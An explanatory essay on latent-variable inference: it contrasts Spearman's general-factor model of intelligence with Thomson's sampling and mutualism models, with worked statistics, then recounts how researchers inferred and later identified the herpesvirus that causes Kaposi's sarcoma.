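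### From correlations to a hidden variable

Spearman's idea is now known as the one-factor model. A factor is a latent variable in a linear model, and a loading is the strength of its link to one indicator. Suppose that all scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and that test i has the score

Xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

where F is the factor, also with mean 0 and variance 1, λᵢ is the loading, and eᵢ is everything specific to the test, including luck. The important assumption is that the specific parts are unrelated to F and to one another. Once F is known, the tests are then conditionally independent, as the needle and the storm are once the pressure is known.

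The correlation of two tests is the average of the product of their scores. Multiplying out (λ₁F + e₁)(λ₂F + e₂) gives four terms. Three contain a specific part and average to zero, and the fourth is λ₁λ₂F², whose average is λ₁λ₂ because F has variance 1. So

r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

With four tests, r₁₂ × r₃₄ is the product of all four loadings. So are r₁₃ × r₂₄ and r₁₄ × r₂₃, and the model therefore requires

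r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

The difference between any two of these products is called a tetrad, and the model says that every tetrad is zero. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, produce these correlations:

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.30 |

The three products are 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, and each equals 0.168.

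A researcher who has only the correlations can work backwards to the loadings. Since r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃ = (λ₁λ₂)(λ₁λ₃)/(λ₂λ₃) = λ₁², the first loading follows from

0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64 = 0.8²

The factor therefore accounts for 64% of the variance in the first test, although nobody has observed the factor.

Three tests are enough to calculate the loadings but not to test the model, because all three correlations are needed to calculate the three loadings. Four tests have six correlations and only four loadings, so the two extra correlations can be used to refute the model. The barometer example had no such check because it involved only one correlation, between the needle and the storms.

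Spearman's table passes this test only roughly. For classics, French, English and mathematics, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. For classics, French, pitch and music, they are 0.33, 0.38 and 0.41. The squared loading of classics is 0.97 when calculated from its correlations with French and English, but 1.04 when calculated from those with pitch and music. The second value is impossible, since a factor can't account for more than all of the variance. These deviations don't refute the model, because with 22 boys a correlation of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.18, but many other models would have fitted just as well.

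Spearman knew of one other data set he could check for a hierarchy, from students at Columbia University, and it matched his pattern only to a limited extent. He attributed this to university students choosing which subjects to work hard at, so that their marks no longer reflect natural connections between abilities. The explanation is plausible, but he offered it only after seeing the result.

### Dice without a general factor

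The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson accepted that a general factor produces a hierarchy but denied that a hierarchy proves a general factor. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to simulate test scores. Each "boy" was a throw of 145 dice, and his score on each of ten "tests" was the total of certain dice. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test each. The other 36 counted towards several tests, but never more than five, so there was no general factor.

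Two totals correlate if they share dice. The correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each test. One test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, so their correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson arranged the overlaps so that the 45 correlations formed a hierarchy. On average they differed by only 0.016 from the correlations in a set of tests that did have a general factor. He estimated that psychologists would have to test more than 1,000 people to tell the two sets apart, far more than they had ever tested.

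Thomson and his students then threw the dice for a class of 36 boys and applied Spearman's own test for a general factor, which should give a value of about 1 if the factor exists. The average was 1.04, or 1.01 on a stricter version of the test. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish general ability from overlapping groups of smaller factors, but he did not claim that general ability was a fiction.

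Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. Thomson agreed that they weren't random but replied that this did not matter, since Spearman's test had accepted them. In later versions of the theory he made the overlap random, which removes the impression of a trick. The mind now contains a large number N of small independent elements, which Thomson called bonds. They might be inherited traits, habits or pieces of knowledge. Test i draws at random on a share pᵢ of them, and the score is their sum. Two tests then have about Np₁p₂ elements in common, so their expected correlation is

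Np₁p₂ / √(Np₁ × Np₂) = √(p₁p₂)

Suppose there are 10,000 elements, and four tests draw at random on shares of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. The first test uses 6,400 elements and the second 4,900. About 3,136 elements are in both, so the expected correlation between the two tests is 3,136/√(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. All six expected correlations match those of the one-factor example, because the square roots of the shares are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The tetrads are therefore zero apart from small chance deviations. With 10,000 elements, the correlation between the first two tests would typically deviate from 0.56 by only 0.004.

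Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, worked out how to fit Thomson's model to real scores and found it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two models imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

### Abilities that help one another

In Thomson's theory, the tests correlate because they use some of the same elements. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) showed that abilities that start with nothing in common can become correlated by helping one another grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop problem-solving strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. The paper draws an analogy with lakes: if clean water, fish and plants support one another, a lake that is good in one respect will tend to be good in the others, and a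 factor analysis would find a "general factor" of lakes.

In their model, which they call mutualism, ability i has level xᵢ and grows according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit Kᵢ, which might depend on the brain tissue it uses. The second term is the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. The growth rate aᵢ affects how fast the ability develops but not where it ends up. Growth stops when

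xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends above its own limit by an amount that depends on all the others.

van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and were independent of one another. When the abilities did not interact, the final levels were uncorrelated. When every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05, the correlations were all close to 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted the data well. It also fitted a third simulation, in which the abilities did not interact but their limits were correlated, as a real general factor would make them.

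Solving the equation for the final levels shows why. If S is the sum of a person's 16 limits, then

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2S)/1.05

Every ability contains the same term 0.2S, so the abilities correlate, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.51. Thomson's model would give the same value if each test drew on 51% of the elements, and Spearman's would if each loading were 0.71. But S is only a sum of unrelated limits. One person may have a high S because of an excellent memory and another because of a gift for language, whereas in Spearman's model two people with the same F have the same amount of the same thing.

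In simulations of the mutualism model, the correlations stayed positive even when nearly a fifth of the interactions between abilities were harmful. When the abilities formed four groups, with strong links within groups and weak links between them, the results looked like those of real test batteries, with four group factors and a general factor above them. Some versions of mutualism match a factor model exactly, while others, such as one in which the abilities help each other in a circle, match none.

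### One set of correlations, many sets of factors

Real batteries usually need more than one factor, and this creates another ambiguity. Suppose that three verbal and three spatial tests correlate at 0.58 within each kind and at 0.40 between the kinds. With two uncorrelated factors, the correlation of two tests is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other. A general factor with loadings of 0.7 on all six tests, and another with loadings of 0.3 on the verbal tests and −0.3 on the spatial ones, reproduces the correlations:

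0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.40

If we plot each test as a point whose coordinates are its two loadings, the correlations depend only on the points' distances from the origin and the angles between the lines joining them to it. Rotating the axes therefore changes the loadings but not the correlations. A rotation of 45 degrees replaces the general factor with a mainly verbal factor and a mainly spatial one. If the factors are allowed to correlate with each other, even more sets of loadings fit the same correlations.

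| Choice of factors | Loadings of verbal tests | Loadings of spatial tests |
|---|---|---|
| General factor plus a verbal–spatial contrast | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 and −0.30 |
| Uncorrelated verbal and spatial factors | 0.71 and 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.71 |
| Verbal and spatial factors that correlate at 0.69 | 0.76 and 0 | 0 and 0.76 |

All three rows fit equally well, however many people take the tests. Researchers usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. This is reasonable for describing scores, but it is not evidence about causes. As Revelle recounts, later psychologists including Thomson and Louis Thurstone grouped tests into several "primary" abilities instead of one. These abilities also correlated, as in the last row, so hierarchical models now place Spearman's g above them. According to an article by Ian Deary in The Psychologist, g accounts for about 40–50% of the variance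 in a varied set of tests.

Even a researcher who knew that there was only one factor, and knew all its loadings, could not calculate anyone's value of F exactly. In the example with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the best linear estimate of F from the four scores has a correlation of 0.89 with F and captures 78% of its variance. The rest of F is uncorrelated with the scores. If we keep the estimate and reverse the sign of this remainder for everyone, we get a different variable that also satisfies all the model's equations. Its correlation with the original F is only 0.784 − 0.216, or about 0.57.

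Statisticians call this problem the indeterminacy of factor scores, and it shrinks as tests are added. With 40 tests that each have a loading of 0.6, any two variables that satisfy the equations must correlate at 0.91 or higher. But adding tests doesn't show whether F is a single ability, a sum of elements or the result of abilities strengthening one another.

### Evidence beyond the correlations

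The theories do make different predictions about what happens when something changes.

| | General factor | Random elements | Mutualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice at one task | Helps only that task, unless it raises g itself | Helps tasks that share the practised elements | Helps all tasks a little, if it raises the ability's limit |
| Scores in early childhood | Predict adult scores if g is stable | No prediction without further assumptions | Predict adult scores poorly at first, then better |
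| A gene that affects scores | Affects all tests in proportion to their loadings, if it acts through g | Affects the tests that use its elements | Affects one ability strongly and others weakly |
| Injury to one part of the brain | Can damage a specific ability or g | Damages many abilities, if the elements are scattered | Damages one ability strongly and others weakly, if they still interact |

Training experiments usually find large gains on the practised task and small or no gains on very different ones. This is weaker evidence against mutualism than it seems. In the simulation with 16 abilities, raising the limit of one ability by 1 raises its final level by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19, a sixth as much. The gains in the other abilities also take time to develop, so a short experiment with a few dozen people could easily miss them. Training that only gives an ability a head start,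 without raising its limit, would have no lasting effect.

The best support for mutualism comes from child development. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a long-term study from 1949 that found almost no correlation between test scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18. The correlation rose during childhood and was high from about age 11. Their model reproduces this pattern because early scores depend on starting levels and growth rates, which don't affect the final levels. The study doesn't rule out a general factor, though, since tests for infants may be poor measures of it. Van der Maas and colleagues also quote other researchers' complaint that theories of g don't account for development. If they're right, those theories make no prediction that the study could contradict.

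Evidence that test scores are partly heritable doesn't show which explanation is right either, because people could inherit g, Thomson's elements or the limits in the mutualism model. Studying individual genes would be more informative. A gene that acts through g should affect the four tests in the example in the ratio 8 : 7 : 6 : 5, while there is no reason to expect that ratio from a gene that affects one element or one limit. But a gene that affected many elements at once could also produce effects close to that ratio.

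The usual argument against Thomson's model is that some brain injuries cause very specific impairments, whereas random sampling predicts general ones. Van der Maas and colleagues report this objection from two defenders of g, Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen. Eysenck and Jensen also pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few elements, and that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the tasks seem to share most of their elements. These are good objections to a model in which elements are scattered at random through the brain, but they are weaker against the general idea of overlap, because the elements for one skill might lie close together and a task that looks narrow might use many.

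Injuries that affect only one ability are also a problem for mutualism. If an injury destroyed one of the 16 simulated abilities and the growth equation still applied, the average level of the others would fall from 12 to 10. Proponents can avoid this prediction by assuming that abilities help one another mainly while they are growing, but they would then need evidence for that assumption.

Recent work hasn't settled the question. Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, ask which brain regions differ in size or shape between people with high and low scores on g, and what biological properties those regions have. Such maps can suggest where to look for a cause, but regions would also correlate with g if scores depended on many elements spread across them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development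 and Intelligence*, argue that psychologists need models that explain how thinking works and develops, and also why people differ. Each theory would then make more predictions that could prove false.

### Why the total score predicts anyway

A school that wants to know which applicants will do well doesn't have to choose among the theories. Suppose that later grades correlate with the four tests at 0.48, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.30. The sum of the four scores has a standard deviation of 3.00, which follows from the correlations among the tests, so its correlation with grades is

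(0.48 + 0.42 + 0.36 + 0.30) / 3.00 = 0.52

This is higher than for any single test, because the specific parts of the tests partly cancel in the sum while the shared part accumulates. The calculation needs only the joint distribution, so an applicant would get the same forecast under each of the three theories. Spearman would say that schoolwork has a loading of 0.6 on g, Thomson would say that it draws on 36% of the elements, and a mutualism theorist would say that it uses abilities that developed together.

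Intelligence test scores have useful but modest correlations with school grades and job performance. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Bettina Roth and colleagues estimated the correlation with grades at 0.54. For job performance, the standard figure was long the 0.51 that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998, but Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in 2022. They argued that earlier researchers had corrected too strongly for the fact that employers see the performance only of people they hired. With a correlation of 0.54, test scores account for 29% of the variance in grades, and using them reduces the typical prediction error by 16%. With a correlation of 0.31, they account for about 10% of the variance in job performance and reduce the typical error by 5%. All these figures include statistical corrections, so the raw scores predict somewhat less well.

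Test scores can also be stable for decades. The medical news outlet AJMC quotes Deary as reporting correlations of about 0.7 between people's childhood scores and their scores some seven decades later. These people had taken part in surveys of Scottish schoolchildren that Thomson helped to run.

Thomson saw no conflict between doubting g and using tests. *Intelligence, Education, and Society* (Deary, Brett and colleagues, 2025) describes 37 of his lectures to schools, teachers and the public, few of which discuss what intelligence is. He developed dozens of tests for selecting pupils, and British schools used millions of copies. He thought he had a moral duty to find intelligent children whom schools might otherwise overlook. For that purpose, it was enough that a high score predicted success in a more academic school.

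The usual conditions on prediction still apply. Thomson discussed coaching in a 1952 lecture. Coaching can make test scores a weaker predictor, just as the number of books in a home can become a weaker predictor when families buy books to get a more favorable prediction from a model. A selector who treats the score as a direct measure of g may be slow to notice that it has become less predictive.

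### A useful category or a cause?

People can easily mistake a predictive link for a causal one. The AJMC report says that higher childhood intelligence is "linked to" a longer and healthier life, and in the same sentence that it reduces the risk of heart disease, stroke and dementia by 20–25%. The second claim implies that raising a child's intelligence would lower these risks. The link alone doesn't support that, because wealthier parents, for example, might improve both test scores and health.

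People who treat g as a cause can argue that if many variables correlate, they probably share causes. We can add these shared causes together, call the sum a variable, and measure it well with an average of the scores. The sum influences the scores even if nobody can change it directly. This works well in Thomson's own model, where the sum of all 10,000 elements correlates at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with the four tests. These are exactly Spearman's loadings, and the sum screens the tests off from one another apart from small chance deviations.

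*A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025), an invited comment on the article about Thomson's lectures, makes a similar argument against Thomson. Tredoux contends that each element is already a small piece of general ability, because it can contribute to any test, so Thomson assumed g instead of explaining it away. Tredoux also rejects Thomson's claim that the laws of chance alone produce a hierarchy. The tetrads vanish because every test draws on the same pool of elements, with a fixed probability for each test and independently of the other tests. Thomson's theory doesn't explain how a mind given a Latin exercise would select the right proportion of its elements or combine their contributions.

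Tredoux is right that the hierarchy follows from these assumptions and not from chance alone. It is also fair to say that Thomson never described a mechanism, and he avoided saying what the elements were. But the two theories differ in substance, because they imply different results for interventions. If F is a single quantity, raising it by one standard deviation raises the four tests by 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. In Thomson's model there are many ways to raise the sum, and they affect the tests differently. Improving 1,000 elements that the first test uses and the second doesn't would raise only the first of these two scores, while improving 1,000 that only the second uses would raise only the second. The sum rises equally in both cases.

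Medicine has a similar problem with total cholesterol, which predicts heart disease. Raising it has no single effect, because the result depends on whether the increase is in LDL or HDL cholesterol. Whether to call such a sum a cause is partly a question of words, but it is a mistake in practice to expect a predictable result from changing it.

Spearman and Thomson both came closer to this position than their long quarrel suggests. Spearman's phrase "or group of functions" allowed for more than one cause. Tredoux quotes a 1950 passage in which Thomson said that his objections would disappear if factors were treated as statistical coefficients, perhaps no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. Thomson added that g might still be real in that it was useful and influential in people's lives. He dropped these concessions from the next edition of his book.

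### When a latent variable can be identified

A latent variable is identifiable if the data and assumptions together leave only one answer. Researchers can make it identifiable with several kinds of assumption, each of which removes a different ambiguity.

Researchers commonly assume that the indicators are pure, meaning that each depends on a single latent variable and has no other connection with the rest. Suppose that the first two tests in the four-test example both require fast reading, which raises their correlation from 0.56 to 0.66. The formula that uses tests 2 and 3 now gives the first test a squared loading of 0.66 × 0.48/0.42, or 0.75, when the true value is 0.64. The researcher can detect the problem from the tetrads, because the product r₁₂r₃₄ rises to 0.198 while the other two products are still 0.168. Either the first two tests or the last two must have an extra connection.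 If the researcher knows that it is the first two, the formula with tests 3 and 4 still gives the correct value, 0.48 × 0.40/0.30 = 0.64.

Assuming pure indicators makes the loadings identifiable within a factor model, but it can't show that the factor model is correct. Thomson's model, in which each test draws on a random sample of elements, also produces zero tetrads. If Thomson's model were true, a researcher who assumed pure indicators would estimate the share of elements each test draws on and misinterpret it as the test's squared loading on a general factor.

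The ambiguity of rotation can disappear if the factors are independent and not normally distributed. Suppose two independent factors A and B are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. The new factors are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is zero the other isn't. A researcher can find this dependence in the full joint distribution, though not in the correlations, and can reject the rotation if they require independent factors. If A and B were normally distributed, the rotated factors would be independent too, and the researcher couldn't distinguish the two pairs with any amount of data.

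In general, independent factors that are mixed linearly can be identified, up to their order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is normal and there are at least as many measurements as factors. Noise in the measurements makes this harder. The method is well suited to separating voices recorded by several microphones. It is less promising for intelligence, because verbal and spatial ability probably aren't independent. Also, if Thomson's theory is right and scores are sums of thousands of small elements, they would be close to normal whatever the distribution of each element, with little of the non-normality that the method needs.

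Interventions can help identify latent causes when passive data can't. If a researcher changes one latent variable and leaves the others alone, the indicators that respond are the ones that depend on it, directly or through other variables. A treatment that acted only on a general factor would change every test score in proportion to the test's loading. Treatments that changed the scores in many different proportions would suggest several causes. But it is hard to know that a treatment acts on only one latent variable when nobody can observe any of them. Researchers could avoid this problem by finding the proposed cause and measuring it directly, as virologists later did for Kaposi's sarcoma. Psychologists have proposed mental speed, working memory and brain size as the physical or mental basis of g, but van der Maas and colleagues note that none is generally accepted as its single cause.

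## Kaposi's sarcoma: an unseen cause inferred and then found

The evidence for Spearman's general factor still consists mostly of correlations. With Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that usually appears as dark patches on the skin, researchers inferred a hidden cause from correlations and later found it. In 1990 the epidemiologist Valerie Beral and her colleagues concluded that AIDS patients with this cancer had probably caught an unknown infection besides HIV, and they described who was likely to carry it. Four years later, another group found a new virus in the tumours. It was common in the populations Beral's group had described and rare in most others.

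### Two rare diseases in the same men

Doctors knew of three forms of the cancer before 1981. *Recent insights into the pathogenesis of Kaposi's sarcoma* (Fife and Bower, 1996) describes a slow-growing form in elderly men of Mediterranean and Jewish descent, a more severe one in children and young adults in sub-Saharan Africa, and one in transplant patients taking drugs that suppress the immune system.

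In June 1981, CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981) described five young gay men in Los Angeles with a lung infection that, in the United States, almost only affected people with severely weakened immune systems. A month later, CDC's *Kaposi's Sarcoma and Pneumocystis Pneumonia Among Homosexual Men* (1981) described 26 gay men, most of them in New York, diagnosed with Kaposi's sarcoma within 30 months. At least four of them also had the pneumonia. Two such rare diseases were unlikely to appear in the same small group at the same time by coincidence, so they probably had a common cause. CDC suggested some shared exposure that damaged the immune system.

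The leading suspect was cytomegalovirus, a common virus, according to Haverkos (2021), who worked on the early investigation. All 12 of the Kaposi's sarcoma patients with test results showed signs of past or present infection. This was weak evidence, because an earlier survey had found antibodies to the virus in 94% of gay men. The probability that 12 gay men chosen at random would all have antibodies is 0.94¹², or about 0.48. Some patients also had active infections, which were much less common among healthy men, but these could have been an effect of the disease, since a weakened immune system allows the virus to flare up. Haverkos also recalls asking why a familiar virus should suddenly cause an epidemic.

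### Poppers as a misleading correlate

Another suspected cause was a group of inhaled drugs called nitrites, or "poppers", which many gay men used. All five Los Angeles pneumonia patients had used inhalant drugs. In June 1982, CDC's *A Cluster of Kaposi's Sarcoma and Pneumocystis carinii Pneumonia* cited a New York study in which amyl nitrite exposure was associated with a higher risk of Kaposi's sarcoma.

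The correlation was real, but men who used poppers also tended to have more opportunities to catch sexually transmitted infections. Invented figures show how this could make a harmless drug look dangerous. Suppose 1,000 men have many sexual partners and 1,000 have few. In the first group, 80% use poppers and 40% carry an unknown infection. In the second, 20% use poppers and 5% carry the infection. Within each group, poppers and infection are unrelated. Of the 1,000 men who use poppers, the number infected is

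800 × 0.40 + 200 × 0.05 = 330

and of the 1,000 who don't, it is

200 × 0.40 + 800 × 0.05 = 120

People who use poppers are nearly three times as likely to be infected, so a doctor could use popper use to predict who carries the infection, even though giving up poppers would not prevent any cases.

By the end of 1982, doctors had also seen the new syndrome in women, people who injected drugs, and recipients of blood products. This pattern strongly suggested an agent that spread through sex and blood. James Curran, who had coordinated the CDC's task force, recalls in a 1996 note on the first report that US health officials used the pattern to issue advice on sex and blood donation in 1983, before researchers had published the discovery of HIV. HIV explained the immune damage and hence the pneumonia, but it left the cancer largely unexplained.

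### Who developed the cancer

Beral spent a year as a visiting scientist at the CDC before taking up a post in Oxford, according to Cancer Research UK's *High impact science Kaposi sarcoma and AIDS unravelling a medical mystery* (2010). The visit led to *Kaposi's sarcoma among persons with AIDS* (Beral, Peterman and colleagues, 1990), which used the CDC's records of 88,739 US residents with AIDS. Of these, 13,616 (15%) had Kaposi's sarcoma, and the share varied greatly with how patients had acquired HIV.

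| How the patients acquired HIV | Share with Kaposi's sarcoma |
|---|---|
| Gay and bisexual men | 21% |
| Heterosexual contact, born in Haiti | 6.3% |
| Blood transfusion | 3% |
| Injecting drugs | 3.5% of white patients, 2.4% of black patients |
| Heterosexual contact, born in the US | 1.8% |
| Treatment for haemophilia | 1% |

Acquiring HIV through sex doesn't by itself predict a high risk of Kaposi's sarcoma, since Americans infected through heterosexual contact had the cancer less often than people infected by transfusions. Among women infected through heterosexual contact, those with bisexual male partners had the cancer four times as often as those with other partners.

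The cancer's frequency also varied by place. Among white gay and bisexual men with AIDS, 3% had the cancer in Kansas, 30% in California and 31% in New York. In the states where it was most common among gay men, it was also more common in the other groups. None of the 23 other diseases that the CDC counted as signs of AIDS had a similar geographical pattern.

### Why HIV was not enough

Everyone in these records had AIDS. If HIV were the only cause of the cancer, knowing how they were infected should not have helped predict who had it, just as a barometer's needle doesn't help predict a storm once the air pressure is known. But the rate among people infected by one route was about 20 times the rate among those infected by another.

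Greater immune damage in gay men does not seem to explain this correlation, although "has AIDS" is too crude a measure to rule it out. Beral and colleagues cite evidence that AIDS patients with Kaposi's sarcoma had less immune damage than other AIDS patients and lived longer. If AIDS patients had developed Kaposi's sarcoma at the same rate as transplant patients, about 0.05%, Beral and colleagues would have expected 45 cases, but there were 300 times as many. Non-Hodgkin lymphoma, another cancer linked to immune suppression, was about as common in AIDS patients as in other people with suppressed immune systems. Immune suppression could therefore account for the lymphomas but not for most of the Kaposi's sarcoma.

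Beral and colleagues dismissed the idea that different strains of HIV caused different diseases for lack of evidence, but their paper contains a better argument against it. Almost all the transfusion patients had acquired HIV from the blood of gay men, so they should have had the same strains, but only 3% of them had Kaposi's sarcoma.

The other explanations also had trouble with some of the groups:

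- **Nitrites** could not explain the cancer in children, in elderly people infected by transfusions, or in a tenth of AIDS patients in Africa, where people did not use poppers.
- **Genetic susceptibility** should have produced consistent differences between races. White gay men had the cancer about twice as often as black gay men, but among transfusion patients the ratio was reversed.
- **Better diagnosis** in some groups might have caused small differences, but hardly a 20-fold one, since laboratories had confirmed 93% of the cases under the microscope.

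A second infection fits much better. Suppose that the cancer requires both immune damage and an unknown agent. Let v be the share of a group's AIDS patients who carry the agent, and s the probability that a carrier with AIDS develops Kaposi's sarcoma. The share with the cancer is then

v × s

If s is the same in every group, the differences in cancer rates must come from differences in v. If s were 0.5, 42% of the gay and bisexual men would carry the agent, compared with 6% of the transfusion patients and 2% of those with haemophilia. An agent that spread mainly through sex between men would be most common among gay and bisexual men and might reach some of their female partners. It would also be more common in New York and California, where the AIDS epidemic had begun.

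The records alone can't determine v and s separately, because an agent twice as common and half as dangerous would produce the same table. But the model limits v, because at least 21% of the gay and bisexual men must carry the agent even if every carrier develops the cancer.

British records up to March 1990 showed a similar pattern. Of 2,291 gay and bisexual men with AIDS, 23% had Kaposi's sarcoma, compared with 10% of patients who had acquired HIV heterosexually. None of the 316 patients infected in other ways had it. Among the gay and bisexual men, the cancer was more common in those who had probably acquired HIV from partners in the United States or Africa than in those infected in Britain.

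### A description of an unknown agent

Beral and colleagues told other scientists what to look for. The agent should be rare in the United States except among gay and bisexual men and heterosexuals born in Africa, Central America or the Caribbean. It should spread mainly through sex, seldom through whole blood, and even less often through the clotting factors used to treat haemophilia. It should also cause Kaposi's sarcoma in people without HIV, since doctors in New York had just described six gay men who had the cancer but not the virus.

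This description counted against cytomegalovirus, because a survey had found antibodies to it in 54% of heterosexual men as well as 94% of gay men. Chang and Moore (2014), in *Twenty Years of KSHV*, recall that by 1994 researchers had proposed more than 20 viruses, bacteria and environmental exposures, and that none fitted the known pattern of the disease.

### Comparing a tumour with healthy skin

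Yuan Chang, a pathologist at Columbia University, and her husband, Patrick Moore, an epidemiologist, began their search in 1993 with $20,000 and a very small laboratory. Most researchers looking for viruses tried to grow them in animals or cell cultures, which had failed for Kaposi's sarcoma. Chang and Moore used a new method called representational difference analysis. It finds DNA that is present in one sample and absent or much rarer in another, and researchers don't have to guess beforehand what the DNA belongs to.

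The researchers took a tumour and a piece of healthy skin from a man who had died with AIDS. They used an enzyme to cut the DNA of both samples into fragments and made many copies of the short ones. They tagged the tumour fragments, mixed them with about 100 times as much untagged DNA from the skin, and let the strands pair up. Tagged strands of the man's own DNA nearly always paired with untagged strands from the skin, while tagged strands with no match in the skin could pair only with each other. The next step multiplied the pairs with tags on both strands much more than the others. After three rounds of pairing and copying, four fragments stood out.

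Two of the four were human DNA. The other two resembled genes of known herpesviruses, including the Epstein-Barr virus and a monkey virus that causes lymphoma, but matched none exactly. The team then looked for these two sequences in stored tissue, without knowing which samples came from Kaposi's sarcoma. The table shows the results of the most sensitive test, published in December 1994.

| Tissue | Samples | Contained the new sequences |
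|---|---|---|
| Kaposi's sarcoma from AIDS patients | 27 | 25 (93%) |
| Lymphomas from AIDS patients | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Lymph nodes from AIDS patients | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| Lymphomas and lymph nodes from people without AIDS | 36 | 0 |
| Other tumours, infected tissue and routine biopsies | 67 | 0 |

Neither of the two negative tumour samples was a real exception. One contained no Kaposi's sarcoma visible under a microscope, and a separate DNA test, run as a control, failed on the other, probably because its DNA had decayed. This evidence makes the explanations less suspicious than if they had been offered afterwards without any support.

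The second and third rows are the most useful controls. If the virus were just another infection that thrives when immunity fails, it should have been about as common in other tissue from AIDS patients. It appeared in only 6 of those 39 samples. The British researchers Robin Weiss and Thomas Schulz reproduced the results with their own samples.

One early result had worried Chang and Moore. Of the first three AIDS lymphomas they tested, one gave a signal about ten times as strong as the Kaposi's sarcoma. The agent they were looking for seemed very unlikely to be in a third of AIDS lymphomas as well. That lymphoma turned out to be a rare type, now called primary effusion lymphoma, and the virus is now considered a cause of that cancer too. When a colleague tested 193 AIDS lymphomas, only eight contained the virus, and all eight were of this type.

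### A cause or a passenger?

Finding the virus in tumours didn't prove that it caused them. It might have been a common, harmless virus that grew well in tumour tissue. The discoverers acknowledged this in 1994. Tissue collected after the cancer appeared can't show whether the virus or the cancer came first.

Stored blood samples helped to show whether the infection or the cancer came first. In 1996, Shou-Jiang Gao and colleagues reported that 32 of 40 men who developed Kaposi's sarcoma had antibodies to the virus before their diagnosis, compared with 7 of 40 gay men who developed AIDS without the cancer. This rules out the idea that patients usually caught the virus because they had a tumour. By itself, it doesn't rule out a confounder, such as another sexually transmitted infection that usually accompanied this one.

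Antibody surveys then tested the prediction about who should carry the virus. *The seroepidemiology of human herpesvirus 8 (Kaposi's sarcoma–associated herpesvirus)* covered 913 patients and found that infection closely tracked the risk of the cancer. In 1998 Jeffrey Martin and colleagues reported antibodies in 38% of 593 gay and bisexual men in San Francisco and in none of 195 heterosexual men. Of the men who had both HIV and the new virus, about half developed Kaposi's sarcoma within ten years. Multiplying 0.38 by 0.5 gives 19%, close to the 21% in Beral and colleagues' records. The comparison is rough because the 38% includes men without HIV. Still, the antibody tests gave separate estimates of v and s, which the AIDS records could not.

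*Detection of herpesvirus-like DNA sequences in Kaposi's sarcoma* (1995) reported the virus's DNA in tumours from patients with and without HIV, and doctors now associate all forms of the disease with the virus. This would be hard to explain if the virus were only an opportunistic infection in people with AIDS.

Researchers have also worked out much of the mechanism. According to *Immunological Determinants of Oncogenic Virus-Driven Cancers in Africa*, the virus persists for life in certain white blood cells and in the cells that line blood and lymph vessels. Its genes help infected cells survive, promote the growth of new blood vessels and interfere with the immune response. One would expect such a virus to produce a tumour full of abnormal blood vessels. *KSHV and Human Diseases* explains that one viral protein fastens the virus's DNA to the cell's chromosomes, so both new cells inherit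 it when the cell divides.

The current scientific view, in these and other reviews from 2026, is that this virus, called Kaposi's sarcoma-associated herpesvirus (KSHV) or human herpesvirus 8, causes Kaposi's sarcoma, but not alone. *Risk factors for classical Kaposi's sarcoma* (2002) notes that only a small fraction of infected people develop the classic form of the disease. Immune damage greatly increases the risk. In *Kaposi sarcoma incidence in the Swiss HIV Cohort Study*, patients who were not taking combination HIV therapy developed the cancer at a rate of 15.0 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 1.3 among those who were. Treatment was not assigned at random, but the difference remained after adjustment for age, immune cell count at enrolment and the route of HIV infection. HIV therapy can thus prevent most cases of the cancer in these patients, even though its necessary cause is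 KSHV rather than HIV.

### Why the inference could be tested

The hidden variable that Beral and colleagues proposed was an infectious agent, and so a physical thing that a laboratory could detect. They also predicted correlations that nobody could yet measure, for example that infection would be more common among gay men than among people with haemophilia. If the virus that Chang and Moore found had been equally common in both groups, either it would have been the wrong virus or the hypothesis would have been in doubt.

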